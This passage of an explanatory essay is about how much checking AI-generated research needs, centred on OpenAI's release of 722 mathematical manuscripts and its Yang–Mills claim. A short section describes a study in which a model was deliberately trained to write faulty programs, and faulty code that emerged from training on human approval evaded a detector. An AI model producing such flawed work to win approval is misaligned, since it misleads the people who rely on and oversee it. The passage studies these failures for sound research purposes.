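Both teams used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain why one succeeded on ten problems and the other failed on two. The tools around the model and the difficulty of the questions may explain part of it. But the most obvious difference between the studies is that Chen and colleagues' agents received a score after every attempt, so they could try a hundred mediocre ideas and keep the best one. The agents in the other study had to decide for themselves whether an idea had failed or had only been tested poorly, and they usually decided wrongly.

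Success on measurable goals is therefore only limited evidence about unmeasurable ones. It shows that a system can do the work common to both, such as reading, programming and running experiments. It also shows that an improvement can extend beyond the tests that produced it. Chen and colleagues found that when agents worked on several tests at once, their results carried over to a new test, but when agents worked on a single test, their results did not. The new test was also measurable, though, so the study doesn't show whether a system that is good at reducing measured deception is good at deciding what should count as deception.

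Bowkis and colleagues explain why it is hard to find out. Suppose developers want an AI system that can design a good test of whether other models are honest. They can't score that skill directly, so they train the system on one that they can score and that seems closely related, predicting the results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests measure the wrong thing, the system will learn to predict the wrong thing very accurately. The developers can't discover this without a reliable way to judge the new test, which they lacked at the start.

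They suggest practising on questions that are hard to judge for some people but not for others. For example, non-specialists could judge an AI system's answers with whatever help is available, and specialists could then check those verdicts. Researchers could also give a system the notes from a real project that finished after the system's training data ended, and compare its decisions with what worked. Either method would produce a false acceptance rate for judgement-heavy work, which is better than the guess people have now, but neither would cover questions that are hard for everybody.

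A narrower version of Carlsmith's plan still looks reasonable. AI systems can do research with measurable results, and some of it can aim to improve human judgement, for instance by building tools that find mistakes. People can test such tools by hiding mistakes in research papers and counting how many the tools catch, as Bowkis and colleagues also propose.

Mistakes planted on purpose may be the wrong ones to practise on, though. In their 2024 trial, Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at catching faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but hardly better than chance at catching those that emerged from ordinary training on human approval.

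## How much checking is enough before relying on a result?

Every check takes time and effort, and an answer that has passed several can still be wrong. Somebody eventually has to stop checking and decide whether to use the answer. When to stop depends on what they want to use it for.

Suppose relying on a right answer gains G and relying on a wrong one loses L. If the answer has probability p of being right, relying on it pays on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

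p > L / (G + L).

A mathematician who builds on a new theorem might save three months if it is true and waste one month if it is false. She should go ahead if it has more than a 25% chance of being true. An engineer needs 99.9% if relying on a false theorem would do 999 times as much harm as relying on a true one would do good. A theorem that she can reasonably build on may therefore be too uncertain for him to use.

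Relying on a wrong result does less harm if people can undo what they did. A doctor can stop a drug but can't reverse an operation. A mathematician who uses an unconfirmed AI result can easily label it as an assumption, as many did with the Riemann hypothesis, so that everyone knows what to discard if it turns out to be false.

### When a second check adds little

If one check isn't enough, the obvious remedy is another. In the earlier example, a check that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones cut 50 right and 950 wrong answers to 45 and 95. The value of a second check with the same error rates depends on how far the two make the same mistakes:

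| Second check | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Independent | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Accepts 60% of the wrong answers left | 40.5 | 57 | 42% |

The overlapping check in the last row accepts 57 of the 95 wrong answers that had already passed the first check. Tested alone on all 950 wrong answers, it might still accept only 95, the same number as the independent check. So two checks can each have a good record but add little to each other. When researchers tested AI judges on questions with known answers, the judges' mistakes tended to overlap a lot.

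The overlap can determine whether to use the answers at all. If a right answer is worth $10,000 and a wrong one costs $20,000, relying on an answer pays only when it is more than 67% likely to be right. Using all 140 answers that passed one check would lose $1.45 million. Using the 50 that remain after an independent second check would gain $215,000, so that check is worth up to about $1,500 per answer checked. Using those that remain after the overlapping check would still lose $735,000. The sensible decision would then be to use none of them, the same as without the second check, so any money spent on it would be wasted.

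Repeating checks is a slow way to make up the difference. If every further check let through 60% of the remaining wrong answers and 90% of the right ones, six would be needed to match one independent check. By then the checks would have rejected just over half of the right answers.

Adding a different kind of check is usually better than repeating the same kind. Checking a proof with a third or fourth Lean kernel would not reveal that the formal statement is wrong, but a specialist who reads the statement might notice.

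### What a clean sample shows

Reviewers often can't check every result carefully even once. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts online at once. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that just going through the list of summaries, about 40 pages long, was overwhelming, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The natural response is to check a sample.

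Suppose specialists check 60 randomly chosen manuscripts and find no errors. If 5% of all the manuscripts were wrong, the chance of this result would be about 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. That is unlikely but possible, so a cautious reader should allow for an error rate of up to about 5%, or some 36 papers. As a rule of thumb, if specialists check n papers and find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To bring the limit down to 1%, they would have to check about 250 papers, a third of the release, and find no errors.

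This assumes that the specialists notice every error. If they miss half, the limit doubles to about 10%. Two teams can estimate how many errors they miss by reading the same papers separately. Suppose one team finds eight errors, the other finds six, and four are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's errors, so it probably found about half of all errors, and the total is about 12. The teams have found ten between them, so about two remain. But if some errors are hard for everybody to notice, the lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

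The sample also has to be random, whereas people mostly read papers that are famous, close to their own work or suspicious. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field, number theory, thought seven were relevant, and found that only one had a Lean proof. That is a sensible use of his time, but his selection can't be used to estimate an error rate for the other 692.

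Errors can also come in clusters. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a single wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Treating each manuscript as independent when sampling will therefore underestimate how much the true number of errors could vary, so it would be better to sample groups of papers that depend on each other.

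### Counting the October manuscripts

News reports gave different totals for this release, mostly because they counted different things. As Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains, OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into families, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the percentages behind the approximate figures here:

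| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems that OpenAI gave the model |
| 722 | Manuscripts |
| 372 | Families of results, which reports of "over 300 problems" refer to |
| About 234 | Problems that OpenAI claims to have solved completely (63% of 372) |
| About 100 | Problems that it claims to have solved in special cases (27%) |
| About 156 | Main results with a complete Lean proof (42%) |

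Understanding AI counts 706 "significant results" without explaining how. That figure is close to the number of manuscripts and nearly twice the number of families, so it probably overstates the number of separate problems involved.

The model produced something worth releasing for about 9% of the problems it tried. Readers can't tell from this figure how often its answers were right, because OpenAI has not published the thousands of failures. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, who checked the Riemann proof, wants OpenAI to publish them. The unverified manuscripts would deserve more confidence if the model had mostly admitted defeat on the problems it failed. If it had instead produced 2,000 confident but wrong proofs that OpenAI filtered out, readers would have to trust the filter a great deal.

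Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the majority that lack a Lean proof. The Lean proofs also need some checking. Leech and colleagues point out that four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In the first days, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts in addition to the three it withdrew. Some changes were minor, such as updating a citation, but others repaired proofs or corrected claims. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but the share with errors is probably higher, since few people can have read most of the manuscripts by then. At the end of November, Infobae still reported that 42% had Lean proofs and that three had been withdrawn.

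Some famous results are less certain than they look because they depend on other papers. One manuscript claims to settle Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can determine if any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, its 62-page proof relies on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release. If each of the three papers has a 95% chance of being right and their errors are independent, there is only about an 86% chance that all three are right and the conclusion is proved.

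By contrast, the proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 has been checked in Lean, and people outside OpenAI have repeated the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. Anyone who accepts the later proof of the full Riemann hypothesis must also accept this result, because the hypothesis says that all nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. A mathematician can safely build on the 7/8 result, but she should cite the Hilbert paper only as an assumption until somebody has checked it and the two results it needs.

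It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have released the unverified papers at all. Alex Townsend of Cornell argued that it should have announced the Lean-verified ones first. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the unformalised results might contain errors. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it wants the results to enable further progress and promises to add more formal proofs to the repository as it obtains them. It also keeps the earlier versions of corrected papers public. The withdrawal within a day of publication is some support for this policy. Still, the release would have been easier to use if OpenAI had clearly separated out the results with no Lean proof, under a heading such as "conjectures with a proposed proof".

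### Three more claims, and a proof kept back

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three further results and tried a different way of releasing each, as Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes.

OpenAI simply published the mathematical result. Engadget calls it a proof of Sogge's local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how solutions to the wave equation behave. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* calls it a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a puzzle about turning an infinitely thin needle in as little space as possible. Both descriptions make sense because mathematicians already knew that local smoothing implies Kakeya. They had previously proved Kakeya only for dimensions up to three.

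For the computer science result, a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, OpenAI published the model's output and also asked a group of experts to explain it. The group includes the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, who know better than anyone what a disproof has to achieve. The hypothesis is about a standard puzzle in which the aim is to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations to try. Roughly, the hypothesis says that the number of steps any method needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers use it to prove theorems of the form "if the hypothesis holds, this problem is hard." If it is false, those theorems are still true but no longer show that any problem is hard.

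OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a rigorous sense, but it did not publish the proof. It gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists led by David Gross. They said they would like to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it.

There were good reasons for this. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes an announcement in which OpenAI said it had a written proof on 9 September but waited until the Lean version was finished on 16 October, because the work was so long and complex. The committee later said that it had neither expected nor asked for the claim, and that it thought it had a duty to check the claim before distributing it. A wrong proof of that length could waste months of other people's time.

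But OpenAI had already announced the result. Outsiders had no means of testing it for two weeks, and they waited even longer for the written proof. The committee compared its role to that of moderators who screen papers before a preprint site posts them. A commenter on *The Shepherds Release the Flock* replied that such moderators don't publish extraordinary titles and abstracts while holding back the papers. That seems right, because a company that needs time to check a proof can wait to announce it until the check is done.

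On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published the Lean code, which runs to about a million lines. The physicists had compared the formal statement with the problem, but they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. After complaints about the secrecy, the committee later released the 1,147-page written proof as well.

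They haven't ended the argument, which is mostly about what the theorem means. The official description of the prize problem, by Edward Witten and committee member Arthur Jaffe, excludes what it calls weak existence unless somebody also proves further properties of the theory. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that OpenAI proved only weak existence.

The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on shows the difference. It never settles down, but every other term is 1, and that selection does. A general theorem guarantees that some selection from any bounded sequence will settle down. It doesn't determine where, and a different selection may settle somewhere else, as the remaining terms here do at −1. Physicists build Yang–Mills theory on a grid of points and then make the grid finer. Weak existence means that some selection of ever finer grids leads to a limit, which leaves open whether the limit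 is unique or has the properties physicists expect. If the critic is right about what the code proves, OpenAI has not settled the existence half of the prize problem as officially worded, even if every step of the proof is correct.

OpenAI also claimed a "completion of the Standard Model", the established theory of known particles. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* objects that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. It also calls the committee's assessments of this part highly incomplete. Its tone is very hostile, but any particle physicist can check whether the construction has a Higgs field. It would be unwise to treat the check of the pure Yang–Mills theorem as a check of the broader claim.

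### Who does the checking, and who pays?

As OpenAI has released more results, each has tended to receive less human checking. In May 2026, when its model solved Erdős's problem about equal distances in the plane, the company sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, nine of whom signed a 19-page companion paper. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) contrasts this with August, when OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean proof. OpenAI listed the 12 formal statements that a reader needed to compare with the 249-page paper, but described the formal versions only as "agent-reviewed". In October, most of its main results had neither a published review nor a Lean proof.

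A result can cost much more to check than to produce. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result cost between $100 and $1,000 to produce. If a specialist's time costs $100 an hour, a week of checking costs $4,000. OpenAI pays to produce the results and gets the publicity, while universities and volunteers bear most of the cost of checking them. A week of checking for each of the 372 families would cost about $1.5 million. NPR estimates that OpenAI spent $15 million to $20 million, more than ten times as much, on its September attempt at the Millennium problems and a few others, so the company could evidently afford it. It would be better to pay through an independent body than to hire reviewers directly, because reviewers who depend on a company for work have some reason to be kind to its results. Funding also wouldn't solve the shortage of reviewers in fields that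 have only a dozen specialists.

Mathematicians have objected to this arrangement since the Navier–Stokes announcement. On 11 September, 25 Fields medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which warned that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about an advisory board. The mathematicians and the company agreed to set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members are unpaid and can advise any AI company, but they have no power over company decisions. OpenAI said the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue new results.

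People were suspicious of AGMAI because it began with a call from OpenAI. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) answers that the members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements, and that the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides their legal and technical support. Better evidence of the group's independence came in October, when it publicly called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills material.

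On 29 September, AGMAI recommended publishing results promptly, disclosing the model, prompts and computing power, and avoiding marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. A week later, OpenAI disclosed the average computing power and the number of problems attempted, but published prompts for only ten of the proofs. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that AGMAI also stressed that its involvement did not validate any of the results. Readers who see nine distinguished names connected with a release could easily miss this.

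Other institutions can do more by changing incentives than by checking papers. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, warned about convincing proofs with nearly invisible errors and about companies announcing results through press releases instead of journals. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to work out what universities could do. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that academic incentives change with the value of different kinds of scholarly work, that subject experts guide the libraries of formal proofs, and that large shared projects credit those who take part, though it notes that these changes may temporarily add to faculty workloads. If hiring committees reward people for finding fatal errors in AI proofs, more people will look for them. OpenAI's expert groups use a similar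 incentive, since the company leaves all academic credit to the people who write the explanations.

The Clay Mathematics Institute instead waits two years after a result is published before awarding a prize. This gives people a chance to use the result and find errors, but it helps only if they read the work carefully. Hundreds of experts will study a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while an obscure manuscript from the October release could be online for ten years without anyone reading it closely. The rule also applies only to people who want the prize, and OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the one for Navier–Stokes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

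### Enough for what?

For somebody who wants to use one of these results, the amount of checking should follow from the use:

| Use | If the result is wrong | A reasonable amount of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for ideas | A few lost days | A quick read |
| Proving a further theorem | The new theorem loses its support | A Lean proof whose statement a specialist has read, or a clearly labelled assumption |
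| Putting it in a textbook | Many students learn a mistake | The same, and several specialists who can explain the proof |
| Changing a system that people's lives depend on | Harm that nobody can undo | Independent checks of different kinds, then a small trial |

Most physicists don't need to check the Yang–Mills result much, because they won't use it. They already trust the theory because its predictions match experiments extremely well, and Witten doubts that the proof will change how they work, though he calls it a very important milestone. A mathematician who wants to build on the limiting theory needs to know whether the theorem proves more than weak existence, so she should have a specialist read the formal statement first.

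Researchers can respond to a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by looking for faster algorithms now, since they risk only their own time if it is wrong. A company that runs large scheduling or database systems has no reason to change anything yet, because even a correct disproof may lead only to methods that are too slow at any practical size. If someone writes a faster program, the company can time it on its own data and check the schedules it produces without trusting the disproof.
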